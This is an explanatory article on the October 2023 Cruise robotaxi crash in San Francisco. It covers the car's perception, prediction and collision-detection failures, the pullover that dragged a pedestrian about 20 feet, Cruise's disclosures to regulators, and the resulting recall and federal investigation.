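# The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2, 2023 in San Francisco

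## What happened at Fifth and Market Streets that night?

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and dragged her. A human driver in a Nissan Sentra had first struck her in a crosswalk, throwing her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle began to brake only a moment before its front bumper hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again to pull over, with the woman underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping again. The Nissan driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

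Most of the public detail about those seconds comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyzed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company knew and whom it told. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses paid rides. The 20-foot figure is Exponent's estimate. The US Department of Justice puts the distance at "over 20 feet" in its summary of an agreement that resolved a criminal case over how Cruise reported the crash.

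### The intersection

It was 9:29 p.m. and dark, with some street lighting. Cyril Magnin Street meets Market Street at a right angle and continues on the other side as Fifth Street, with two lanes in each direction. South of Market, a bike lane behind flexible posts runs between the right-hand southbound lane and the curb. The speed limit is 25 mph. The Cruise vehicle was waiting at the red light in the right southbound lane, with the Nissan beside it on the left.

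While they waited, the woman crossed Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped at the far corner. The light turned green for the two cars and both pulled away. About two seconds later she stepped into the crosswalk over Fifth Street, again against the signal, and walked from west to east across their path. She crossed the Cruise vehicle's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane.

Her reason for pausing is partly a matter of interpretation. In the video, Exponent's analysts saw her waving or signaling, possibly to the northbound traffic ahead of her. They saw no sign that she looked left toward the Nissan. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), who combined the findings of the two investigations, infers that oncoming cars had blocked her way and that she was asking them to let her through. He adds that this had probably distracted her from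 the Nissan.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph without braking. It carried her on its hood and then its roof as it swerved left and back to the right, and she fell into the right-hand lane. The Nissan had stopped, or nearly stopped, at a slight angle near the line between the lanes when the Cruise vehicle struck her at about 18.6 mph. Neither car was over the speed limit.

### The car and its driving system

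The Cruise vehicle was a modified Chevrolet Bolt, an electric hatchback, with about 5,091 miles on it, which Cruise had named "Panini". It had no driver or passengers. On the morning of the crash, technicians had cleaned its sensors and run calibration tests because the car's systems had flagged the right front camera for recalibration. Exponent reviewed 19 work orders and the car's logs and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. If nothing was broken, the car's behavior that night came from its design. Koopman draws the same lesson, that safety work has to cover what a system is unable to do as well as the parts that can fail.

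An automated driving system is the hardware and software that takes over the driver's job. This car's sensors included cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software detects objects around the car, labels each one (“car”, “pedestrian”) and keeps a track of it, which is a running record of its position and movement. A prediction model, built by machine learning, estimates where each tracked object will go next. Planning software chooses the car's path and speed, and may slow the car or shift it sideways if another road user's predicted path conflicts with the car's own. The system had a track for the woman about 38 seconds before the Cruise vehicle hit her, when she was still on the sidewalk north of Market Street. The system can also detect that something occupies the road ahead without identifying it, which is roughly the state it was in just before the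 impact.

Another part of the software, the collision detection system, determines whether the car has hit something, on which side, and how badly. It classifies anything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It uses this classification and the place of impact to estimate how likely an injury is, which determines what the car does next. In an emergency stop, the car stops and stays where it is. In a pullover maneuver, which Exponent calls an "outermost lane stop", it moves to the edge of the road before parking.

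Pulling over is meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, away from moving traffic. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term means a stable stopped state that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, with no guarantee that the risk is the lowest available.

The car also monitored itself for faults. When it detected one, it entered a degraded state, which Cruise ranked from 1 to 5 by how much driving ability was left. In state 1 the car could finish its shift, in state 3 it had to pull over, and in state 5 it stopped quickly in its own lane. Panini was not in a degraded state just before the crash.

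Cruise had a remote assistance center in Scottsdale, Arizona, where hourly workers watched the fleet around the clock and suggested routes to stuck cars. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to ...*, describes cubicles with three computer screens each. The workers advised the cars but did not drive them continuously, and nobody was supervising Panini in real time as it crossed Market Street. By the time the first three seconds of video reached Scottsdale, the car had begun to pull over.

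Cruise had been running driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charging for them since June 2022. City officials complained repeatedly that its cars sat disabled in traffic, blocked transit vehicles or got in the way of emergency crews. The state hearings on Cruise's permits were bitter. In the summer of 2023, a week after the Public Utilities Commission's latest approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the passenger in the car was hurt. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then asked the company to scale back.

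### The rescue

Someone called 911 at 9:31 p.m., according to a San Francisco Fire Department news release that did not identify the caller. CBS News' *Hit-and-run driver strikes pedestrian, who is then run over by robotaxi* puts the call at around 9:35. The earlier time fits better with the timeline in the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report. According to Luu's notes on that report, emergency crews arrived between 9:33 and 9:38, and firefighters were using heavy rescue tools to free the pedestrian at 9:40.

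Responders found her beneath the left rear axle. Before lifting the car, they had to be sure that it would not move. Firefighters and police contacted Cruise's remote staff to make sure that it was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman hospitalized after a car hits her and a self-driving vehicle pins her*. Captain Justin Schorr, a fire department spokesman, said that the staff disabled it remotely. His account, in Firehouse's *San Francisco Firefighters Rescue Woman Trapped Under Driverless Car* (2023), is the fullest one of the rescue. The heavy rescue squad raised the car with hand tools and hydraulic spreaders, the "jaws of life", and pulled her out. Schorr said that a driver can usually tell the crew how long a person has been under the car, but this car had no driver, and no witness could tell them either.

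In a statement carried by ABC7 News' *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver ...*, Cruise said it kept the car in place afterward because the police had asked it to. At about 1:30 a.m., the police let Cruise take the car back to a company facility instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video. Cruise therefore had possession of the car when the full recordings were retrieved from it.

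An ambulance took the woman to San Francisco General Hospital. Schorr described her injuries as traumatic, multiple and life-threatening, and she arrived in critical condition. Mission Local (2024) reported that she stayed there for months. The hospital had discharged her by mid-May 2024 but declined to tell Mathews anything more. Neither the authorities nor Cruise has released her name.

Fortune (2024) first reported a settlement on May 14, 2024, citing a person with knowledge of the matter who put it at between $8 million and $12 million. A Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2024) gave the same range, also from an unnamed source, and dated the deal to earlier that year. Cruise would not confirm to Mission Local that it had settled. The extent of the pedestrian's recovery is not public, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) described her condition that May as unknown.

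### The police finding

The San Francisco police completed their collision report on October 6, 2023. They judged the Nissan's driver "most at fault", based on statements, video and physical evidence at the scene. They cited that driver under two sections of the California Vehicle Code, one on yielding to pedestrians and one on a driver's duties after a crash that injures somebody. They also cited the woman. The finding that the Nissan's driver was "most at fault" leaves open whether the Cruise vehicle could have done better, both before it hit her and after.

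Police had neither the Nissan nor its driver at the scene, but they had pictures from the Cruise vehicle. Its left-hand camera had filmed the Nissan at the red light with old damage on its passenger side: a cracked hubcap, a bent fender and a mirror hanging loose. There is no public sign that police ever found the driver. On October 31, 2023, they refused a records request from the journalist Jason Koebler, citing an open investigation in the reply posted with Koebler (2023), *Cruise incident (San Francisco Police Department)*. In the latest update, on May 16, 2024, Mathews reported that the investigation was still going on.

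### Where the account comes from

Exponent's report, dated December 12, 2023, is the closest thing to a technical record of the crash. Its engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the car's data frame by frame with the company's own visualization tool. They also made a limited inspection of the car, interviewed Cruise staff, and reviewed Cruise's existing root cause analysis. They treated the collision and the car's later movement as separate problems because they believed no single root cause could explain the whole incident.

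The weak point of Exponent's report is that it relies on evidence from Cruise. Exponent wrote that it "cannot guarantee the accuracy or completeness" of what it received, and that it had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Its assignment did not include reviewing Cruise's safety culture or its technology in general. The public copy is also heavily redacted to protect confidential business information. Most of the description of the perception software is blacked out, as is much of the part on collision detection. Even the headings are redacted for two subsections, one on the collision and one on the car's response to it. The remaining text is mostly video reconstruction, speeds and times, and the conclusions. An outsider can follow Exponent's reasoning about how the system misjudged the impact but cannot check much of it. Koopman gets further than most by merging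 the timelines of the two reports and reading values off the published graphs, but he is working from the same material and so cannot confirm it independently.

Cruise retained the law firm Quinn Emanuel after the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The DMV said, among other things, that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's report leaves the safety of the cars to others. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. They interviewed no regulators or other public officials, so their findings on any disputed meeting rely on Cruise's people and records.

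The firm represented both Cruise and its parent, GM. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, but the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) found nothing in it about GM's own discussions and almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

The witness accounts are also incomplete. Four contractors who had been at the scene gave no interview, some because Cruise had since laid them off. About a week after the crash, two remote assistance operators told a Cruise colleague what they had seen and heard that night. Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after the December 14 layoffs. One then declined to talk and the other did not reply, so the lawyers had to rely on the colleague's notes. Another agent who was on shift in Scottsdale that evening told Mathews that nobody from Cruise had ever asked them about the crash.

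## Could the Cruise vehicle have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the Cruise vehicle could have stopped short of the woman if its software had commanded braking at the moment she landed in its lane. The software did so about half a second later. It is harder to say whether the car should have reacted faster, or slowed down before she was in its lane.

### The last eight seconds

Exponent counted time backward from the moment the Cruise vehicle's front bumper touched the pedestrian, and the table below does the same. Most of the figures are Exponent's, but Koopman read the two lowest speeds off the published graphs.

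| Seconds before contact | Event | Speed of the Cruise vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | The system starts tracking the pedestrian | Slowing for the red light |
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the Cruise vehicle's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 | The system loses its continuous track of her | 17.6 mph |
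| 1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the Cruise vehicle's lane, 21.5 feet short of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| 0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision | About 19 mph |
| 0.3 | The system correctly classifies her for the last time | About 19 mph |
| 0.25 | The system sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |

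The Cruise vehicle was gaining speed for most of this time. Its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane, although it accelerated at about 3 mph per second, which is normal for a car pulling away from a light. The system had predicted at 7.7 seconds that she would cross, and it predicted that she would be clear before the car arrived. That was correct, since the Cruise vehicle was slightly behind the Nissan and had still not reached her when the Nissan hit her, 2.4 seconds after she left the Cruise vehicle's lane.

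At 4.6 seconds the Cruise vehicle moved toward the right of its lane. Koopman suggests this may have been because of the pedestrian in the next lane. It began moving back 0.3 seconds later. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise vehicle held its speed for about a second, then began to accelerate gently again. It was still accelerating when she fell in front of it.

The Nissan's brake lights were another possible warning, but Exponent gave two different times for them. In its summary, they came on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. In its detailed reconstruction, they came on 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan, 1.07 seconds before the Cruise vehicle hit her. The later time is more credible because Exponent matched it to particular video frames. By that timing, the brake lights gave about one second of warning instead of almost three.

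### What the system predicted

When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise vehicle's system was not predicting that either of them would enter the vehicle's path, so its criteria for slowing down were not met.

The planning software did not consider that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. According to Exponent, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision by 4.8 seconds before the Cruise vehicle struck her. The system therefore had this information almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, but it had no rule or model for treating it as a reason for caution. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent an impact in the next lane or predict its results.

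Predicting where the Nissan would throw her would have been much harder than predicting that it would hit her. There may also have been a simpler reason for caution, since Koopman thinks she might have been heading back toward the curb she had come from, which would have taken her across the Cruise vehicle's lane. The system estimated that she was moving at 2.6 mph when the Nissan struck her, but Cruise's public copy of the analysis leaves out her direction. The unredacted data would show whether Koopman's guess is right.

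Within a second of the first impact, the system also lost its continuous track of her. It sometimes recognized her as a pedestrian and at other times registered an unknown object whose position it could not follow accurately. At 0.41 seconds, a component called the collision checker predicted an impact with unidentified "occupied space". The car braked for that space, which it had not identified as the pedestrian it had been tracking for more than half a minute.

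Koopman counts this fallback among the things that went right, since the car treated an unidentified object as a possible pedestrian and braked hard for it. But he objects that the system in effect stopped accounting for her when its tracking broke up. Someone who has just been hit by a car a few feet away is almost certainly still close by, and he thinks the software should have allowed for that.

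### Room to stop

At 18.4 mph, a car covers about 27 feet per second. To stop within 21.5 feet, it needs to decelerate at about 17 feet per second squared (its speed squared, divided by twice the distance), or a little over half the acceleration of gravity. The car's brakes could slow it faster than this, but they needed a moment to take effect.

Exponent allowed for that delay, but the public copy does not give its length. It can be roughly estimated from Exponent's figure of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking from about this speed. Slowing at a steady rate, the car would cover 15 or 16 feet in that time, leaving five to seven feet, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second, for the brakes to respond. That delay would explain why the commands sent at 0.25 seconds took only 0.5 mph off the car's speed before it hit her.

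The deadline for braking, 0.78 seconds before contact, was also the moment she landed in the lane. A system that reacted only to her arrival there would have had no time to detect her and decide what to do. The actual system took about 0.37 seconds to predict a collision and another 0.16 to send out commands, 0.53 seconds in all. Koopman accepts that some delay is unavoidable. He also notes that a car that brakes more readily on doubtful readings will do more "phantom braking", or stopping for things that are not there. Still, a somewhat faster response would probably have made the impact gentler. Exponent agreed that braking between 0.78 and 0.25 seconds before contact could have made the collision less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

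Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the driving system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That conclusion is reasonable for a system that waits until somebody is in its lane, but for one that reacts to the first impact, it is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise vehicle did, and the braking deadline was 0.78 seconds before the second impact. A system that reacted to the first impact would therefore have had about 2.1 seconds to call for the brakes, which leaves a second and a half to spare even with the half-second delay the system showed later.

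Exponent may have meant a milder reaction than a full stop, such as easing off the accelerator. Alternatively, human reaction times may have influenced its judgment about a computer. The summary bases the statement on stopping distances alone, but the conclusions base it on stopping distances "and human factors analyses". The public text does not settle which explanation is right, but its numbers support the narrower conclusion that braking for the crash in the next lane would have prevented the second collision, while waiting to brake until she landed would have prevented it only with an instant response.

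### Would a human driver have stopped?

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. This conclusion depends on perception-response time, the time a driver needs to notice something, recognize it as a hazard, decide what to do and begin to do it. Exponent used ranges from earlier research of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one.

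For a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact, Exponent used the slower range of reaction times. Adding 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking brings the total to 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, more than the 2.9 seconds available.

Exponent did not publish the same calculation for an alert driver, but its figures make it possible. Adding a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to the same braking time gives 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, which is within the 2.9 seconds available. This assumes that the driver was already watching the woman and the Nissan, had a clear view of both, and braked hard as soon as they collided. It also assumes that the driver was going as fast as the Cruise vehicle and had equally good brakes.

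Both calculations are too strict because they require the car to have stopped by the time it would otherwise have hit her. Braking delays the car's arrival, so it could still be moving at that time and stop before reaching her. Exponent calculated that the Cruise vehicle could have stopped in time if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before contact, although the braking itself would have taken longer than that. If the same deadline applies to a human driver, the driver needed to respond within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact. Most drivers in Exponent's slower range would have missed that deadline, and the fastest would have just met it.

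The comparison therefore depends on whether the hazard was unexpected, and Exponent had good reasons to think so. It was night, oncoming headlights could have dazzled a driver, and the pillar beside the windshield could have hidden the impact. Drivers do not normally expect a person to be thrown into their path from the next lane. Exponent also drew on research that distinguishes actual hazards from potential ones, which usually don't require a driver to change anything.

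However, the woman had been standing in front of a moving car for 1.8 seconds before it hit her, so an attentive driver in the next lane could have anticipated the collision and moved a foot to the brake. Exponent accepted that some reasonable drivers would have noticed the impact and braked or swerved, while others would not have reacted. "Likely not" is therefore a fair description of an average driver caught by surprise, but not of every careful driver. Once she was in the lane, though, no human driver could have stopped in time, because even the fastest response in either range takes longer than 0.78 seconds.

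Most of the excuses a human driver could offer do not apply to the Cruise vehicle. No pillar blocked its view, and when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, a camera recorded the impact and the system correctly labeled her as a human.

### Accelerating toward a person in a crosswalk

Koopman criticizes the car's behavior at an earlier point, when it was speeding up toward the woman as she crossed in front of it. He cites section 21950(c) of the California Vehicle Code, which requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to be careful and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe. In his reading, this duty seems to apply regardless of the traffic signals.

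The "or" in that rule weakens Koopman's case somewhat, because it lets a driver protect the pedestrian in ways other than slowing down. He is also firmer in some places than others, writing once that the car "potentially violated" a road rule and elsewhere that the rules required both cars to slow down. The police cited the Nissan's driver under another part of the same section but did not cite Cruise.

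Exponent's implicit answer is that the system expected her to be out of the lane in time, and she was. Cruise staff similarly wrote, in notes for a meeting with federal regulators the next morning, that she was "well past our lane of travel" (quoted in Koopman).

This answers the charge that the car nearly ran into her while she was crossing its lane. But Koopman's main point is about the margin for surprises. He argues that if she had noticed the Nissan in time, she might have run back toward the sidewalk, across the Cruise vehicle's path. A car that accelerates because its lane will probably be clear has less time to react if that prediction is wrong.

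Based on the speeds in the table, if the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 43 feet from the point of contact when she landed, instead of 21.5. Even after the same half-second delay, it would have had more than 30 feet left, and a car at that speed needs well under 21.5 feet to stop. Neither Koopman nor Exponent makes this calculation, and it assumes that the Nissan's movements, her fall and the software's delay would all have been the same. On those assumptions, holding that speed would have prevented the collision even if the car could not predict where she would fall.

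Federal regulators investigated the wider question of whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, but did not settle it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the inquiry on October 16, 2023. Besides crash reports, it had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions. In each collision, the car "took avoiding action but was unable to avoid a collision".

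That is true of October 2, but the car began avoiding action a quarter of a second before contact, and the finding does not cover its speed in the seconds before that. NHTSA closed the inquiry after Cruise recalled the software to change what its cars did after a collision and then went out of business.

### Was it foreseeable?

Cruise staff thought it unfair to expect the car to anticipate the crash. The notes for the federal meeting included the answer that it "would not be reasonable to expect" the Nissan to hit the woman and her to end up in the Cruise vehicle's lane. After a meeting with the California DMV the same day, staff called the regulators' questions about anticipating such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", phrases Koopman also quotes.

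The exact sequence was unusual, but Koopman argues that cars do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes, and that this type of event is foreseeable even if nobody can predict the particular path. A design team could decide that calculating such a path is impractical and still program the car to slow down when a collision beside it looks likely. He adds that a risk of severe harm is not acceptable just because it is rare, since serious crashes are rare for every driver.

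This position seems stronger, and Exponent partly agreed with it. Exponent attributed the collision to the Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane, but it also listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor in the crash.

Finally, Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard by which it judges the car. He says Exponent treats the car as a highly capable robot when it accelerates toward a pedestrian on the confident prediction that she will be gone, as a naive one when it fails to predict her collision with the Nissan, and as an immature one when it loses track of her. When the question is whether the car could have stopped, he says, Exponent instead compares it to a reasonable human driver, who could not have reacted that fast.

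Exponent could answer that these are separate questions, which it dealt with separately. A comparison with a reasonable driver is also normal in an injury case, and Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, describes Exponent as a firm "known for working with defendants". But the human standard is a poor excuse for this car. Koopman notes that the industry commonly argues that driverless cars are safe because they see more than people do and react faster. The Cruise vehicle had seen the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and it did not brake until she was lying in front of it.

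## Why did the car move again after it had stopped?

The Cruise vehicle moved again because its software misidentified the positions of both the woman and the car. The software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it, so it started a pullover instead of keeping the car stopped. It also did not detect that the car had already stopped in a lane where a pullover could end, so the car drove forward.

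### From contact to final rest

All but one of the times below come from Exponent's report, which Cruise published with redactions. Koopman took the time for remote assistance from Quinn Emanuel's findings.

| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the system registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her, which triggers the anti-lock brakes |
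| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 3.8 | Wheel slip triggers the traction control |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance connects to the car |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final rest |

The car braked hard after the impact, at a peak of 1.17 times the acceleration of gravity, and stopped with its front bumper ahead of the Nissan, which was on its left. The posts of the bike lane were on its right. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet in seven seconds. Its speed peaked at 7.7 mph but averaged only about 2 mph, so it was moving much more slowly for most of that time.

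### How a frontal impact became a side impact

The collision detection system combines several streams of data and registers a possible collision when they pass a threshold. It classifies the impact as front, rear, left or right based on where its tracking placed nearby objects just before contact.

On October 2, the software's track of the woman was wrong. The software had been losing and regaining her since the Nissan hit her, and by the last moment before contact, most of her body was out of view of the lidars this system relied on. Koopman attributes this to the car's body blocking their view of the area close to it. They could detect only one leg, bent up and out toward the Nissan's lane. Exponent concluded that the system had too few consistent detections to locate her, and that the track it used put her beside the car. The leg's direction fits that error, but Cruise redacted most of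 the pages that would show how the software arrived at it.

The system classified the crash as a side impact, which it rated as less severe than a frontal impact, so it ordered a pullover maneuver. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

By Exponent's account, the car would have stayed still if it had located her correctly, but recognizing her as a pedestrian would have changed nothing at the moment of impact. The collision detection system counts any unidentified object as a vulnerable road user, so it was already treating whatever it had hit as a person. A different explanation circulated at the time. On October 24, Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, told a colleague that the California DMV's main concern was that the car "did not distinguish between a person and another object" underneath it.

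That makes the design harder to defend. Koopman objects to any car moving off on its own after hitting something its software identifies as a likely person. Even if the woman had been at the side of the car, it would have driven away from a collision with a pedestrian without determining what had happened to her.

### The lane edge

The pullover was supposed to end in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so it did not have to move. But its semantic map, which labels road features such as lane edges, had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the car's position as a place to stop.

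Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. The map error was an incorrect label, which the public copy of Exponent's report does not give. Since the car met the location requirement, a correct label would probably have kept it stopped, even with the impact recorded on the wrong side. If so, correcting either error would have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that some map errors are inevitable, so a car's safety after a collision should not depend on an error-free map.

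### What stopped the car

The car's wide-angle left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it did not classify or track them. At a meeting the next morning, a federal regulator asked whether the car's sensors could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, said yes, according to notes that Quinn Emanuel cites. The camera did capture her legs, but the driving system did not use the image.

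Two seconds into the dragging, the traction control came on because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion. Koopman reads from Exponent's graph that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, far faster than the car was traveling. The left rear wheel was also turning differently from the other three. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state and ended the pullover.

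Cruise had designed that response for malfunctions, and it stopped the car without the software ever recognizing that somebody was underneath.

Exponent described the result as an "immediate stop". Koopman disagrees, citing the phrase "gradually slowing to a stop" in Cruise's own list of degraded states. The timing supports him, since the car took three seconds to stop from no more than 7.7 mph, although it had just stopped from 18.6 mph in less than two seconds.

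Without the wheel slip, the car could have dragged the pedestrian much farther. Cruise had programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a safe place to stop, according to Quinn Emanuel's account of an October 3 meeting. At that meeting, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

Exponent compared the car's behavior before the collision favorably with a human driver's, but wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

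### What remote assistance saw and heard

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second video of the collision to the remote assistance center in Arizona. Staff there had live video and audio within five seconds, apparently with a slight delay. One operator recalled seeing a "ped flung onto hood of AV" and added: "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Both accounts come from a Cruise colleague's notes of conversations eight to ten days later.

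Koopman takes the operator's first recollection literally and concludes that the woman was at least partly on the Cruise vehicle's hood before it ran over her. In Exponent's reconstruction, she landed face down on the road 0.78 seconds before contact. Exponent's version is better supported because it is based on the video. The operator may have been remembering the Nissan's hood, which had carried her moments earlier.

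Remote operators in Arizona could not have prevented the movement, which began 1.83 seconds after contact. If their connection to the car opened five seconds after contact, the car had already been dragging the pedestrian for more than three seconds, and wheel slip ended the maneuver 0.8 seconds later. To stop the car sooner, an operator would have had to interpret a delayed picture and send a command within those 0.8 seconds, which is less time than most drivers need to brake.

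Cruise's early explanation included a larger role for remote assistance than its later one. Before the October 3 meeting with federal regulators, Wood prepared an answer saying that remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which the car was designed to pull over. The timing makes it implausible that a human judgment triggered the maneuver. On October 16, Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved on its own and that remote assistance gave input only after the final stop.

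Koopman also found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the city's emergency services. He considered Cruise lucky that a bystander did.

### A system working as built

Exponent's finding that nothing in the car had failed is consistent with what the car did, because each part of the software could follow its instructions correctly and still pass on a wrong result. The lidars measured what was in view. The tracking software produced a position from too little information, the collision detection system used that position to infer which side of the car had been hit, and the planning software carried out the response that Cruise had assigned to a side impact. The lane edge was clearly wrong, but that error was in the map data.

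Safety engineers call this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that a system is not capable enough for the situation even though nothing in it has broken. Monitoring for malfunctions therefore does little to catch it. On October 2, nothing checked whether the position was good enough to act on. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. The software had lost track of a woman whom another car had just hit a few feet away, and he considers that reason enough to require human approval.

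The absence of a fault does not settle who is responsible. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame for harm involving AI systems, uses the crash as an example of how the lack of a human driver can obscure a negligence case. It treats the pullover as a product liability issue and Cruise as the relevant defendant, because Cruise designed and made the software that controlled the car after the collision.

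Cruise had written rules for what its car should do after a collision, and the car failed because it applied the wrong one. A driving system that learns from examples can instead fail because it has no examples of what to do after a collision. The model tested in *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which was trained only on successful drives, accelerated after many simulated crashes, often into further ones.

### The recall and the federal investigation

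On October 3, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how well it detected pedestrians, including people under a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on October 26, two days after the DMV suspended its California permits.

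Cruise submitted a recall on November 2. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of the driverless software that had the collision detection system. It described the defect as a pullover "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response", and said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. NHTSA registered the recall on November 7 as number 23E-086. The agency's acknowledgment letter, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), states that further movement could worsen injuries or cause another crash.

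The remedy was a wireless update to the collision detection system. Cruise said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. That is plausible because a correctly identified frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. However, the recall report does not explain how the update worked or mention the map error. Cruise had installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service.

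Cruise estimated that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision over five million miles is about 39 percent if the rate is one per 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it is one per 100 million. A single crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it fits the more frequent end of Cruise's range better.

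The first part of the sequence has since happened elsewhere. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

NHTSA's own investigation, PE23-018, looked more broadly at how cautiously Cruise's cars drove around pedestrians. The opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2023), drew on four incidents, including an earlier crash that had also injured a pedestrian. The agency was also concerned about the dragging. On October 13, an NHTSA official had told Cruise that many there were concerned "that you didn't stay stopped", according to a Cruise employee's notes.

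NHTSA closed the case on January 14, 2025, citing the recall and the fact that none of Cruise's driving systems remained on public roads. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, some about avoiding pedestrians and others about what its cars did after collisions. The reports include five pedestrian collisions, three of which caused injuries. NHTSA repeated Cruise's claim that the updated car would have stayed still, but it reported no test of the claim and reserved the right to act again.

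### Moving out of traffic or waiting for a human

Pulling over has a safety purpose, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise said it designed its system to minimize risk and disruption after a collision. The company was also under pressure over robotaxis stranded in the street, and Koopman suspects this influenced the design. He agrees that getting out of the way quickly is desirable, but thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, whatever the public pressure. In a second paper, Koopman (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

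His argument is the stronger one when the car collides with anything the software presumes to be a person. Connecting to Arizona took five seconds at most, so asking would have blocked a street with a 25 mph limit only briefly. Moving also had no benefit, since the car was already in the outermost lane. His argument could be weaker after a minor collision between two vehicles on a fast road, where a stationary car is a greater danger and nobody is likely to be underneath.

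Waiting for a remote operator helps only if the operator makes the right decision. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines an operator who tells the car it is "OK to pull to side of road" and misses the signs that it is dragging somebody. He points out that remote staff see less than a person in the car would, and may have little time to understand a scene. Cruise's records lend some support to this worry, because the company first classified the crash as minor. However, the operators had heard the bumps, and the woman's legs were visible on camera. A rule that kept the car still until somebody had checked around and beneath it would be safer than one that required only permission to move.

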